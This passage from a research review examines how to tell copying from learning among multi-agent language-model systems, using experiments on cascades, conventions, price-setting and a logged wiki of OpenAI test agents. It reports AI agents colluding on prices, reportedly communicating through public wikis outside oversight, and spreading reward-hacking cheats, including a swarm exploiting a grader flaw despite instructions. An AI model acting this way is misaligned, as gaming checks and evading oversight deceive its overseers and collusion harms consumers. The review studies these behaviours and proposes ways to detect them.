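Closed models limit what an operator can learn. The operator can't block attention and usually can't reuse the original random numbers. If the developer hides the model's reasoning, the operator may be unable to restore an agent halfway through a task. The operator also has to run any replays before the developer withdraws that version of the model. Outside researchers rarely have the saved contexts that a replay needs. For example, the wiki that OpenAI's test agents used recorded what the agents wrote but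 not everything they had read, so nobody could replay their decisions from the public record alone.

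## Is the agent copying, learning, or adjusting to what its peers changed?

A replay can show that a peer's message made an agent add the pause, but not why. The agent may have repeated code it saw in the message, or learned from it that the database takes two seconds to open. It may have added the pause because reviewers more readily accept changes that match the rest of the repository. It may also have been responding to shared tests that the peer's own pauses had slowed.

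Copying, learning and adjusting to what a peer changed are all forms of peer influence, and all three move the agent towards what its peer did, but only repeating whatever it sees would be blind copying.

Manski classifies interactions by what one agent's action changes for another. The action can change expectations, when an agent learns from what others did and what happened to them. It can change preferences, when an option becomes more attractive because others choose it, as with driving on the left. Or it can change constraints, when peers alter how easily the agent can choose an option, for example through prices or congestion. Blind copying doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. A taste for conformity would count as a preference, but a language model may repeat a pattern just because the pattern is in its context.

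| Mechanism | Manski's category | Test | Expected result if this mechanism is at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind copying | Preferences, if any | Show the same content without saying that a peer wrote it | The effect remains |
| Learning a fact | Expectations | Give the agent the fact privately beforehand | The peer's action adds nothing |
| Matching for a reward | Preferences | Reward differing instead of matching | The agent avoids the peer's choice |
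| Reacting to changed surroundings | Constraints | Let peers act but hold the price, queue or file fixed | The effect disappears |

One test is rarely enough to tell copying, learning and adjustment apart. A useful fact is still useful after the peer's name is removed, so learning would also continue without the name. Removing it isolates the influence of the source, which Batra and colleagues found to be considerable.

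The private fact is more informative. In the earlier replay example, an agent added the pause in 62% of runs with the peer's message and 29% without it. Suppose the operator puts the database's opening time in the agent's instructions, and the rates become 62% with the message and 55% without it. The message now adds 7 percentage points instead of 33, so learning the opening time could explain about four fifths of the message's original effect. But if the fact alone raised the rate to 98%, the message could add at most 2 points, and the operator would learn little about copying from the test.

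### Following positions or following payoffs

The search game in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* shows how hard it is to tell learning from blind copying by behaviour alone. Sixteen agents look for the highest payoff on a 101-by-101 grid. In each of 15 rounds, an agent picks a square, learns its payoff, and sees every square its three neighbours have picked so far, along with the payoffs they received. A move counted as copying if it landed within three squares of a neighbour's previous choice.

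| Agents | Moves counted as copying | Correlation between copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, default prompt | 77% | 0.25 |
| Language model told to start at random | 86% | 0.42 |
| People, in an earlier experiment | 54% | 0.69 |
| Two Bayesian search rules | 74% and 75% | 0.87 to 0.90 |

The Bayesian agents estimate the whole landscape from the payoffs they have seen, then pick the most promising square. They treat a neighbour's square as another data point and have no built-in tendency to copy it. Yet three quarters of their moves count as copying, so the copying rate can't distinguish copying from learning.

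The correlation between how much agents copy and how much they earn is meant to be a better test of learning. Agents that learn should move towards neighbours who are doing well, so those that copy more should earn more. The paper takes the weak correlation among language-model agents as a sign that they followed their neighbours' positions without paying enough attention to the payoffs.

That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. When one agent finds a high peak and stays there, its neighbours gather around it, and all of them then count as copying and earn high payoffs, so a high correlation may partly reflect how early each group found a peak. The language-model agents also wasted their first round, since 7,677 of their 7,680 opening moves were to the exact centre of the grid. One sentence telling them to start at random raised the correlation to 0.42 and the average payoff by 9.4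 points out of 100, although their prompts were unchanged from the second round on. So the correlation was weak partly because of the shared start rather than how the agents used what they saw.

A more direct test would swap the payoffs shown beside the neighbours' squares. An agent that learns would go to whichever square now showed the high payoff, while a blind copier would go to the same squares as before.

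### Cascades

Learning from others can also produce a herd. In an information cascade, agents sensibly ignore their own evidence because earlier choices outweigh it. Suppose agents choose in turn between two fixes, and each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. If the first two choose the same fix, the third should join them even if its own hint disagrees, because their choices imply two hints against its one. Later agents can't infer the third agent's hint from its choice, so each of them is in the same position as the third.

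The first two hints are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If agents follow their own hint when the evidence is balanced, the herd will be wrong about 16% of the time (0.09/0.58). Adding a thousand agents would not lower that error rate, though pooling their hints would almost certainly reveal the better fix.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) looked for herds using the design of Music Lab, an experiment sociologists ran with people. Each agent read the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. The researchers ran 17 separate populations, or "worlds", for each of 13 models. In one world, 1,440 agents saw nothing about other agents' choices. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations each song had received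 so far. In another eight, they also saw the songs listed in order of popularity.

When agents couldn't see the counts, two random halves of a population gave each song nearly the same share of recommendations, but when they could, different songs became popular in different worlds. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's appeal in the independent world did. This was true for 12 of the 13 models when agents saw only the counts, and for all 13 when the songs were also listed in order of popularity.

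People in the original experiment were influenced too, but in 15 of their 16 worlds, later choices moved back towards the songs people liked independently. The models' choices did not consistently move back. On a standard measure of distance from independent choices, the models diverged about nine times as far as people when they saw only counts, and four times as far with the ordered list. Reasoning models diverged less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure. The comparison is rough because people listened to and downloaded songs, whereas the agents only read lyrics.

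The worlds started out identical and each showed only its own counts, so peer influence must have made them diverge. The agents earned nothing for agreeing, so they probably weren't matching each other for a reward. Learning and blind copying are harder to tell apart. An agent facing 48 unfamiliar titles has little other information, and a count is reasonable evidence of quality. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents examine 12 songs instead of four, the worlds differed less from each other and from the independent one, as expected if agents had relied on the counts because they knew little about the songs. But the main pattern remained. Telling agents that the counts were random numbers would be a sharper test, because an agent that was learning from them should then ignore them.

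### When matching pays

In experiments on conventions, agents have an explicit reason to match. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks and repeatedly paired neighbours. Both agents in a pair chose one of ten letters at the same time, each gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. In 2,000 trials without history, the model chose all ten letters about equally often, so a shared preference for certain letters can't explain why groups came to favour a few. Within about 200 rounds, half the groups were using three letters or fewer.

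If an agent believes that its partner will choose a certain letter with probability b, the expected payoff from choosing that letter is

100b − 50(1 − b) = 150b − 50

The best choice is therefore whichever letter partners have used most. Economists call this rule fictitious play. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared it with reinforcement learning, in which an agent favours the letters that have earned it the most. Suppose an agent remembers one round, in which it chose M and its partner chose Y. An agent using fictitious play would then favour Y, while one using reinforcement learning would rate M lower and the other nine letters equally. The agents' choices fitted fictitious play better at every memory length tested.

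The researchers conclude that the agents acted on beliefs about their partners. But an agent that simply repeated the letter it had most often seen from its partners would make the same choices. The experiment kept the payoffs fixed. Reversing them would distinguish the two explanations, because an agent trying to earn points would then avoid that letter, while a copier would still choose it.

The mechanism, whatever it is, is not specific to one model. Given the same histories, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95% of 240 cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94%.

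Conventions can also mislead an observer who compares separate groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used the same payoffs but only two words at a time. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, so there were 1,365 possible memories. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory, and used these probabilities to simulate very large groups.

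GPT-4o agents with no history had no preference between "White" and "African". Yet the share of groups that settled on "African" rose steadily with size:

| Agents in the group | Groups settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Interaction could even reverse a preference. Single Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned the other way. The reversal comes from how the models respond to a mixed history, which can't be predicted from their first choices.

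Agents that have no shared habit in isolation can come to agree on a word by interacting. If several groups of a thousand such agents all settled on the same word without contact between groups, an observer would probably mistake this agreement for a shared habit. The effect of interaction is easier to detect in small groups because they sometimes settle on different words.

### When peers change the surroundings

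Agents can also influence one another without seeing any peer's choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads each day. If n of the N agents took a road, the trip lasted 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. The agents could not communicate. Each knew which road it had taken and its travel time on each of the past five days, and in most conditions also received a daily broadcast.

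Without a broadcast, the agents were soon nearly all making the same choice. In one run, all 29 agents on the slower road switched while 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on one road. From then on, almost all of them changed roads every day, and the average trip typically took 96 minutes. Their logged choices would agree almost perfectly, and peers did cause that agreement by affecting the traffic, but each agent was trying to avoid the crowd rather than imitate it.

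A broadcast naming the road that had been less crowded the day before cut the average trip to 64 minutes. The researchers then added a one-sentence warning that many drivers would see the same tip and might crowd that road. About 96% of the agents stayed on the other road day after day, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone.

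The shared message seems to explain more of this herd-like behavior than the peers do. In later sessions, people took between 5 and 15 of the 20 seats and increasingly chose the empty road. The agents' response to the warning barely changed, and they took the recommended road at most 2% of the time on average. Peers still mattered indirectly, since their choices determined which road the broadcast recommended. An operator could remove that influence by giving each agent a scripted series of travel times and tips. If the agents still chose alike, they would be reacting to a shared condition.

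The size of the effect depended on the model. The same warning also added time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only about 3 and 5 minutes. Giving the agents less uniform information reduced the average time. In groups of 20, Ezaki and colleagues found an average of 65 minutes when they warned five agents and gave the others plain travel times, compared with 71 when they warned nobody and 95 when they warned everyone.

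### Prices that move together

A seller can copy a rival's price, but that price is also part of the seller's environment, because a rival's price cut takes away customers. Two AI sellers may charge similar prices because they have the same costs, respond to each other, or run on the same model, which solves the same problem the same way.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profits, but the two couldn't exchange messages. Prices rose above the competitive level, at which neither agent could gain in a single round by changing its price alone. This happened with both prompts tested, and later with GPT-5.2.

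After one agent cut its price, the other tended to cut its own and keep it lower for several rounds. Fish and colleagues note that this is consistent with punishing a rival for undercutting. However, ordinary self-interest also makes prices move together. In their market, seller 1's share of potential customers is

s₁ = e^((a₁ − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((a₁ − p₁)/0.25) + e^((a₂ − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where p is price and a is quality, set at 2 for both sellers. With a unit cost of 1, the price that maximises seller 1's profit in a single round satisfies

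p₁ = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s₁)

If the rival charges 1.92, the price that would maximise the two sellers' joint profit, seller 1 earns the most by charging about 1.66. If the rival cuts its price to 1.70, seller 1 earns the most at about 1.57. Seller 1 therefore lowers its price after the rival does because that is more profitable, not to copy or punish the rival.

In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) estimated how much of the apparent punishment in a similar market was ordinary self-interest. A simple learning program set the prices, not the small language model attached to it. The researchers forced one seller to cut its price, tracked the other's response for 25 rounds, and subtracted the response of a seller that cared only about the current round. This self-interested response accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment when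 the rival could see the cut. The estimate of the remainder was too uncertain to show whether sellers that kept the same rival had learned to punish more.

They also randomly assigned sellers to keep the same rival or face changing ones. Keeping the same rival raised profits by 27% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels. The rise was about as large when the pricing program couldn't see the rival's price, and so couldn't copy or punish it. One possible explanation is that two programs learning from the same sequence of prices come to overvalue high prices together, but the researchers' tests only partly supported this.

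Hiding a price from a language model is harder. In exploratory runs where Qwen2.5 models set the prices, keeping the same rival again raised profits when the prompt left out the rival's price, but a seller could work out that price exactly from its own sales. Mistral-7B earned close to monopoly profits whether it kept one rival or met new ones every round. That looks more like a fixed tendency of the model than a response to a particular rival, although Arslan and colleagues did not test whether the model responded to its surroundings at all.

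Influence can also keep prices apart, and an observer who looked only for matching prices would miss it. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes markets in which one language-model agent held its price high while another, which couldn't see that price, learned to charge a little less. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), one agent explained that it would stay just below its rival's price of $1.80 to win customers without starting a price war.

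Bichler and colleagues also found that agents that set a price every round using a full record of both sellers' prices could keep prices high when they faced each other. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and chose probabilities for different prices every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive level. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show that seeing the rival's price caused the difference.

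An operator could test for shared costs by raising the cost of one seller only. If the other seller's price rises too, shared costs can't be the reason. The operator could also run the same model in separate markets to see how similar the prices are without any contact. To separate copying from self-interest, the operator could raise seller 2's price and quality by the same amount. The difference a₂ − p₂ would stay the same, so seller 1 would keep the same customers and the same most profitable price for the round. But if seller 1 copies prices, it would still raise its own.

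## What can deployment logs show about copying?

Operators often have only a log of what their agents did, with no isolated runs, random assignment or saved contexts to replay. The log is much more useful if it shows what each agent could see before it acted. The best public example is the record of the wiki that OpenAI's test agents edited in June 2026. De Marzo and colleagues used it to estimate how much of their behaviour the agents copied from whatever was in view.

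Excluding a few human accounts, the record contains 13,661 edits under 3,099 usernames. Many agents only posted links, so the main analysis covers the 1,201 usernames that wrote at least once on a page about a test question. Each agent had to answer a series of timed questions using public statistics. While it waited for the next question, it could write down the previous one and its answer. Half of the usernames were active for two hours or less, and the agents remembered nothing afterwards. Unless OpenAI retrained the model in the meantime, later agents could learn from earlier ones only by reading what the earlier agents had left behind.

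### Choosing a page and a name

A newcomer could start a page or find one through the list of latest edits, which De Marzo and colleagues call the feed. The wiki had no index, and 88% of its pages had no links from other pages. When agents added to a page that was new to them, that page appeared in the last 100 lines of the feed 89% of the time. They chose pages roughly in proportion to each page's share of those lines (the fitted slope was 0.87, where 1 would be exact proportionality).

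Recent visibility mattered more than popularity. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, one with ten lines in the feed was about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with a single line. Among pages with similar numbers of lines in the feed, having a few past writers raised the chance of being chosen by a factor of about 2.3, but additional writers, up to fifty, raised it no further.

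The tasks alone could produce this slope, even though it looks like copying. Suppose 20% of the active agents have a question about trade figures, and every agent writes only on the page for its own question. The trade page will then hold about 20% of the feed and attract about 20% of newcomers, even if no agent follows another. Because questions come and go, a page's recent activity would also predict the next writer better than its total audience would. De Marzo and colleagues can't rule this out, because their analysis treats every page in the feed as a candidate for every newcomer, whatever its question. Earlier writers probably still had some influence, since an agent that wanted the trade page had to find it.

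The wiki also asked for a username. Agents built theirs from capitalised pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08", and the 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces but only 256 different ones. For eight common pieces, the chance that a newcomer used the piece was close to its share among the last 30 names. A regression that included both the last 30 names and the 30 before them gave coefficients of 0.83 and 0.19, respectively. Another regression gave a coefficient of 0.64 for the names of earlier writers on the newcomer's first page and 0.37 for the names in the feed.

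An OpenAI model doing research might well call itself "OpenAI", "Research" or "Agent" without seeing another agent do so, and it could have taken "OECD" from the questions, since the OECD was one of their sources. Changes in which names were popular are better evidence of copying. "Watcher" was common on 17 June and "Scout" on 20 June, and a fixed habit of the model can't explain that change. A change in the questions might, though it is hard to see why it would favour "Scout".

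### Choosing a word

De Marzo and colleagues also studied 17 cases in which agents could write the same thing in two ways. Two involved names coined on the wiki, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question. Seven were pairs of near-synonyms, such as "deadline" and "horizon", and eight were typographic habits, such as "CONFIRMED" and "confirmed". They modelled the probability that an agent writes form A as

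P(A) = m_A + (1 − m_A − m_B) r

where r is the share of form A among the uses already on the page. If the page has neither form, r is the share among the last 30 uses anywhere on the wiki. The habit rate m_A is how often agents write A when they see only B, and m_B is the reverse.

The two habit rates add up to 0.09 on average for the coined names and 0.28 for the typographic habits. With rates of 0.05 and 0.04 for a coined name, and 0.14 each for a typographic habit, the formula gives:

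| Share of form A in view (r) | Coined name | Typographic habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 + 0.91 × 0 = 5% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.5 = 50.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.05 + 0.91 × 1 = 96% | 86% |

One way to read the formula is that the agent copies a randomly chosen use from the page 91% of the time and ignores the page the other 9%. When it ignores the page, it writes A in five cases out of nine, so an agent that had seen neither form would write A about 56% of the time, not 5%. These habit rates come from agents that had already seen the rival form, so they can't replace isolated runs.

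All three groups of words followed the page closely, with slopes of 0.94 for coined names, 0.86 for typographic habits and 0.79 for near-synonyms, but the coined names are the best evidence of copying. A model may capitalise "CONFIRMED" whenever it makes a definite statement, so two agents can easily do so independently. When an agent with no memory uses a name invented on the wiki, the obvious source is another agent's text. "R4" is a weaker example because it is a natural abbreviation of "round 4" that several agents might invent. The other coined pair, "task clock" and "scaffold", is harder to explain without contact between agents.

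### When the page and the feed disagree

In 348 cases, an agent used one of these forms for the first time when most earlier uses on its page were of one form and most recent uses across the wiki were of the other. The agent used the form more common on its page in 72% of these cases, with a 95% interval of 67% to 77%.

This is evidence against causes that affected every agent alike. If the model were simply more likely to write "CONFIRMED", the feed would usually show that tendency, and a page full of "confirmed" would be an exception. Newcomers would then tend to match the feed. An update to the model would have the same effect, because it would change new writing on every page.

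Agents on the same page may still use the same form for reasons specific to that page, since they usually had the same question at about the same time. If one statistics site prints "1,234" and another "1234", agents may copy the format from the site, making each page consistent without any imitation between agents. The wording of a question could likewise favour "horizon" over "deadline". De Marzo and colleagues found that agents preferred their page's form in all three groups of words, but an analyst would ideally compare pages about the same question that had settled on different forms.

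Some agents had earlier used a different form from the majority on the page. For near-synonyms, these agents switched to the majority form 77% of the time, which a stable personal habit can't explain. For the other two groups, they switched about half the time, as they would if they chose between the forms at random.

These agents seem more open to influence than those on Moltbook, where earlier research summarised in *Got a Secret?* (2026) found little mutual adaptation. That research doesn't rule out copying that starts afresh with every post. The wiki agents also had more reason to share a vocabulary, since they were writing notes for other agents to understand.

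### Three simple models

De Marzo and colleagues built a simulation for each choice to test whether copying could produce the patterns across the whole wiki. These are neutral models, in which agents copy without preferring any option for its quality or its author's prestige. Researchers have used similar models to explain the popularity of baby names.

| Choice | Rule in the simulation | Simulated result | Actual result |
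|---|---|---|---|
| Page | Start a page with probability 0.26; otherwise pick a random line from the last 100 in the feed | 2.8% of pages attract at least 20 usernames | 3.1% |
| Name | Combine three pieces, each copied from the last 30 names with probability 0.93 and otherwise new | The most common piece appears 477 times | 432 |
| Wording | Find a page through the feed, then follow the formula above | Two uses on one page match more often than two on different pages, by 0.15 | 0.19 |

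The page model reproduces much of the unevenness with very few assumptions. Writing on a page moves it back to the top of the feed, where the next agent is more likely to see it, so a few pages attract many agents even though no agent chooses pages for their popularity.

Some of the agreement was guaranteed, however. The researchers chose the rate of new name pieces so that the simulation would match the number of different pieces and the count of the most common one. The wording model has two habit rates for each of the 17 conventions, all estimated from the same record used to test it. The better tests are the features the researchers did not fit, such as the full distribution of name pieces and the gap in agreement between pages.

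Even a good fit doesn't rule out other explanations. Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato (2017), in *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, simulated populations whose members learned from parents, from their own age group or from older people. Different ways of learning could produce similar population-level patterns, though data on changes over time were more informative than a single snapshot. Kandler and colleagues recommend using population-level data to rule out processes that probably didn't operate, rather than to identify the one that did.

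A tradition can persist without faithful copying. *Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which individuals altered what they received, but all tended to alter it in the same direction, and this was enough to keep the population stable. Agents built on one model might do the same. If each agent rewrites its predecessor's note in the style the model tends to produce, the notes will stay alike for weeks, but their shared style will come from the model rather than from the earlier notes.

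The straight-line response doesn't reveal each agent's rule either. An agent that always copied the latest message would, on average, choose each form in proportion to its share of the page. Researchers who study animal culture have a similar dispute over whether S-shaped curves, in which a majority attracts more followers than its share, show that individuals favour the majority. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* (Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2016) argued that such curves can arise even if no individual does. *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission* (Smaldino, Aplin and Farine) replied that the proposed alternatives produce them only under unreasonable conditions. One of those alternatives is a shared preference for one option, which seems reasonable for copies of a single language model.

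### What the record leaves out

Nobody logged which pages the agents read. If an agent didn't read the page it was editing, the analysis still counts it as exposed, which makes the response to exposure look weaker than it was. If the agent had read a page elsewhere on the wiki, the analysis misses a real source. Better logs are possible but uncommon. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found that existing systems often record sources or tool calls but rarely connect them into a full account of how one agent's output influenced another's.

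Usernames also don't always show who wrote what, because an agent could change its name during a test. De Marzo and colleagues treat a renamed agent as a newcomer and say that this can only weaken the measured copying, but it could also strengthen it. If an agent writes "confirmed" on a page, changes its name and writes "confirmed" there again, it will look like a newcomer imitating the page.

*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026), another analysis of the same record, gives some reason to take this seriously. It examined pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours. The two edits came from different usernames in 88.55% of the 27,162 pairs, a smaller share than when the names were shuffled, because agents often made several edits to a page in one session. An agent that changed its username during such a session would seem to copy itself.

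Murtuza's first attempt had found the reverse because of a filtering error. The program kept only pairs with two different usernames, then tested whether different usernames edited together unusually often. All 2,286,667 pairs therefore had different usernames, and the test returned a p-value of about 0.0005. The same error could make coordination look statistically significant in any log.

Agents may also have picked up shared wording through training. According to Murtuza, the investigators who published the record were unsure whether the agents were being trained or evaluated. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suggests that training on earlier runs may have taught later agents which wiki to use. If it also taught them names and phrases, earlier agents would have influenced later ones through the model's weights, and later agents could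 write "task clock" without having read it. But such training would affect agents on every page, so it doesn't easily explain why newcomers followed their own page when it differed from the feed.

### Rare details

The reasoning about coined names applies to any log. A detail that agents rarely produce on their own is good evidence of copying when it appears in two agents' work. The likelihood ratio measures how good:

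likelihood ratio = P(match if the agent copied) / P(match if it worked independently)

Suppose one of the ten coding agents adds a two-second pause and another agent does the same. If copying would produce a match 90% of the time, and 30% of isolated agents add the same pause, the match is 0.9/0.3 = 3 times as likely with copying as without it. Suppose instead that both agents pause for exactly 1,837 milliseconds, which only one isolated agent in a thousand does. If copying would still produce a match 90% of the time, the match is 0.9/0.001 = 900 times as likely with copying as without it.

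An observer who initially gave copying a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, multiplies those odds by the ratio. The odds become 3 to 9 after the ordinary pause, a probability of 25%, and 900 to 9 after the unusual one, a probability of 99%.

Several rare details are stronger evidence than one, but multiplying their ratios is often a mistake. If the second agent's code also contains the variable name "nap_time", another one-in-a-thousand detail, multiplying gives a ratio of 810,000. But if the model nearly always uses that name when it chooses 1,837 milliseconds, seeing both is hardly rarer than seeing one, and the ratio stays near 900. *Cultural linkage* describes a similar problem in research on human culture, where statistics that treat each trait separately can give misleading results when people pass traits on as a package.

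Searching a whole log for coincidences will also turn up some that are due to chance. If 10,000 details each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching, about ten will match by luck. A high ratio is evidence only against independent invention, so it doesn't rule out a shared source. For example, both agents could have read 1,837 in the same configuration file without either copying the other.

### Rare for whom?

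People are poor judges of which details are rare for a language model. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked 200 times for a random number from 1 to 100 gave 42 in 78% of cases. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of cases. If two agents both pick 42, an observer who assumes all numbers are equally likely will calculate a likelihood ratio of up to 100 in favor of copying. The true ratio is at most 1/0.78, or about 1.3.

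A larger range of options does not guarantee variety. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 repeatedly gave the same four-digit PIN, although it had 10,000 to choose from. Anthropic's experiment provides an example from ordinary work, in which 18 agents each named a branch "mvp-game-loop", probably independently.

Investigators therefore have to measure how rare a detail is by running isolated copies of the same model with the same prompt. Another company's model may tend to produce different details, or the same ones. In 28 of 33 cases, the tuned models tested in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) chose 7 most often when picking a number from 1 to 10. The language of the prompt can also matter. In the study of PINs, Kimi K2.5 chose integers almost evenly when prompted in English but always gave the same one in Chinese.

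If a detail never appears in 300 isolated runs, its true rate in such runs is probably below 1%. If a copying agent would reproduce it 90% of the time, the detail is then at least 90 times as likely with copying as without it, which is usually enough to be useful.

Volunteers have used odd names and repeated phrases from the wiki to look for the same agents elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that the volunteers had traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, though much of it was unconfirmed. Agents on two sites might use the same phrase because they had been in contact or because they ran on the same model. Checking whether isolated runs of that model produce the phrase would help to tell which.

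### Planted markers

An operator who controls what agents read can plant a rare detail in it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes software that adds a random code to the text a tool returns, then searches the agent's later output for it. A long enough code has practically no chance of appearing independently. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) lists less conspicuous markers, such as an invented reference number for an academic article or a plausible software version.

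The operator could put a different marker in each agent's repository copy of a colleague's code. If an agent's work later contains the marker that only it received, the text must have come from that copy. The marker doesn't show that the text changed the agent's decision, because an agent that had already decided to add a pause might paste in a colleague's version to save time.

A missing marker is weak evidence against influence, because agents can adopt an idea and write their own version. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. In the first experiment, some agents saw a working cheat. Every agent that cheated wrote original code, so a search for copied text would have found nothing. Yet the example increased cheating among agents working alone, from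 4 of 60 without it to 12 of 60 with it. Telling agents that the example came from a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference.

### A cheat that spread in 27 minutes

Google DeepMind encountered a similar problem in a run that was not designed to study cheating. Clark (2026) describes the company's paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, in *Import AI 472*. One hundred agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 formal mathematics problems and were told not to cheat. They could post on a public board, message each other privately, and read every accepted solution in a shared library.

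After 57 minutes, the agents had properly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get credit for the other 34. Only 14% of the agents cheated, including 5% that had hesitated at first. Another 24% refused and tried to raise the alarm, while 62% never noticed.

The cheating may have spread from the first case, or several agents may have found the flaw independently. All of them ran on the same model and faced the same grader. The easier problems were also running out, so many agents may have begun looking for shortcuts at the same time. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson lists both routes by which misbehaviour can appear suddenly across a group: from agent to agent, and from a shared environment to many agents.

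The cheating increased so quickly that it suggests agents copied it from one another. One of the 100 agents discovered how to cheat in 57 minutes, a rate of one discovery per 5,700 agent-minutes. At that rate, the other 99 agents would have made about 0.5 independent discoveries in the next 27 minutes, but 13 more agents cheated. The calculation assumes that agents were no more likely to look for flaws once they were stuck on hard problems, which is doubtful.

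Records of what the agents read and wrote are better evidence. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that agents found the improper solutions in the library, worked out the method and saved it in their notes. Some also wrote that seeing cheats accepted had convinced them that the threat of punishment was a bluff. An agent's stated reasons may be wrong, but a record that it opened a particular solution and then saved the method is hard to reconcile with independent discovery. This evidence covers only the agents that left such records. One agent announced that it had "discovered" the exploit after others had already used it, so agents' claims of discovery don't establish who found it first.

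The Next Web also reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. This makes the first result less likely to be a fluke, but it also means that agents could find a way to cheat without the first run's library. Running 100 agents on the same hard problems without a library or messages would show how many cheat on their own. If only one did, most of the 14 in the original run probably learned from others, but if ten did, most of the 14 may not have needed to.

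Experiments show that imitation and shared causes are both plausible. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often adopted a teammate's cheat, in 69% to 77% of cases with one kind of source. But in Vaid's teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and instructions without the sentence.

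In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Someone who had only the later part of that log might attribute all the cheating to copying, although a shared instruction had produced the first cases.

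## Can outages, updates and timing stand in for an experiment?

An update to the model behind only some agents, or an outage that stops only some of them, unintentionally creates part of an experiment. Economists call such events natural experiments. To measure peer influence, an analyst looks at the agents that the event did not directly affect. If they change after their peers do, and those with the most changed peers change most, they were probably responding to their peers.

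### Half of a fleet gets an update

Suppose an operator has many repositories with ten coding agents in each, and every agent has a habit rate of 30% for the two-second pause. The developer moves half the agents to a new model version, choosing them by the last digit of an account number. The new version adds the pause 80% of the time, whatever its peers do. Agents on the old version move halfway from their habit rate towards their peers' average. By chance, some repositories contain one updated agent and others contain six.

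| Updated agents in the repository | Old-version agents, before | Old-version agents, after | Average of their peers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| 6 | 30% | 50% | 70% |

After the update, the old-version agents in the two kinds of repository differ by 15 percentage points and their peers' averages differ by 30. The number of updated peers is the instrument, so dividing 15 by 30 gives 0.5, the true strength of imitation.

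If a database slowed down everywhere on the same day, the slowdown would raise the old-version agents' habit rate equally in both kinds of repository, so the division would still give 0.5. An analyst who only compared habit rates before and after would attribute the whole rise to peers.

The method assumes that the update is unrelated to what the old-version agents would have done without it. That is plausible if account digits determine who gets the update first, but much less so if the developer starts with its heaviest users, whose repositories may also have the most failing tests. An analyst can check whether the two kinds of repository had similar rates and trends in the weeks before the update.

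The update must also affect the old-version agents only through their peers' pauses. This assumption is harder to defend, because a new model version can change much more than how often an agent pauses. If it does, the comparison still shows how having updated peers affects an agent, but not how much of that effect comes from copying the pause.

Developers often release an update in waves, which can help rule out a shared cause. If pauses among old-version agents rise on Monday in one repository and on Thursday in another, each time just after the local update, a single slow database can't explain both rises. But the estimated effect depends on which repository serves as the baseline. Suppose agents in the first repository are still adjusting on Thursday, and their pause rate rises from 46% to 48% while the rate in the second rises from 30% to 40%. Subtracting the first repository's rise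 from the second's gives an effect of 8 points instead of 10. A repository that the update hasn't reached is a better baseline, but none remain after the last wave.

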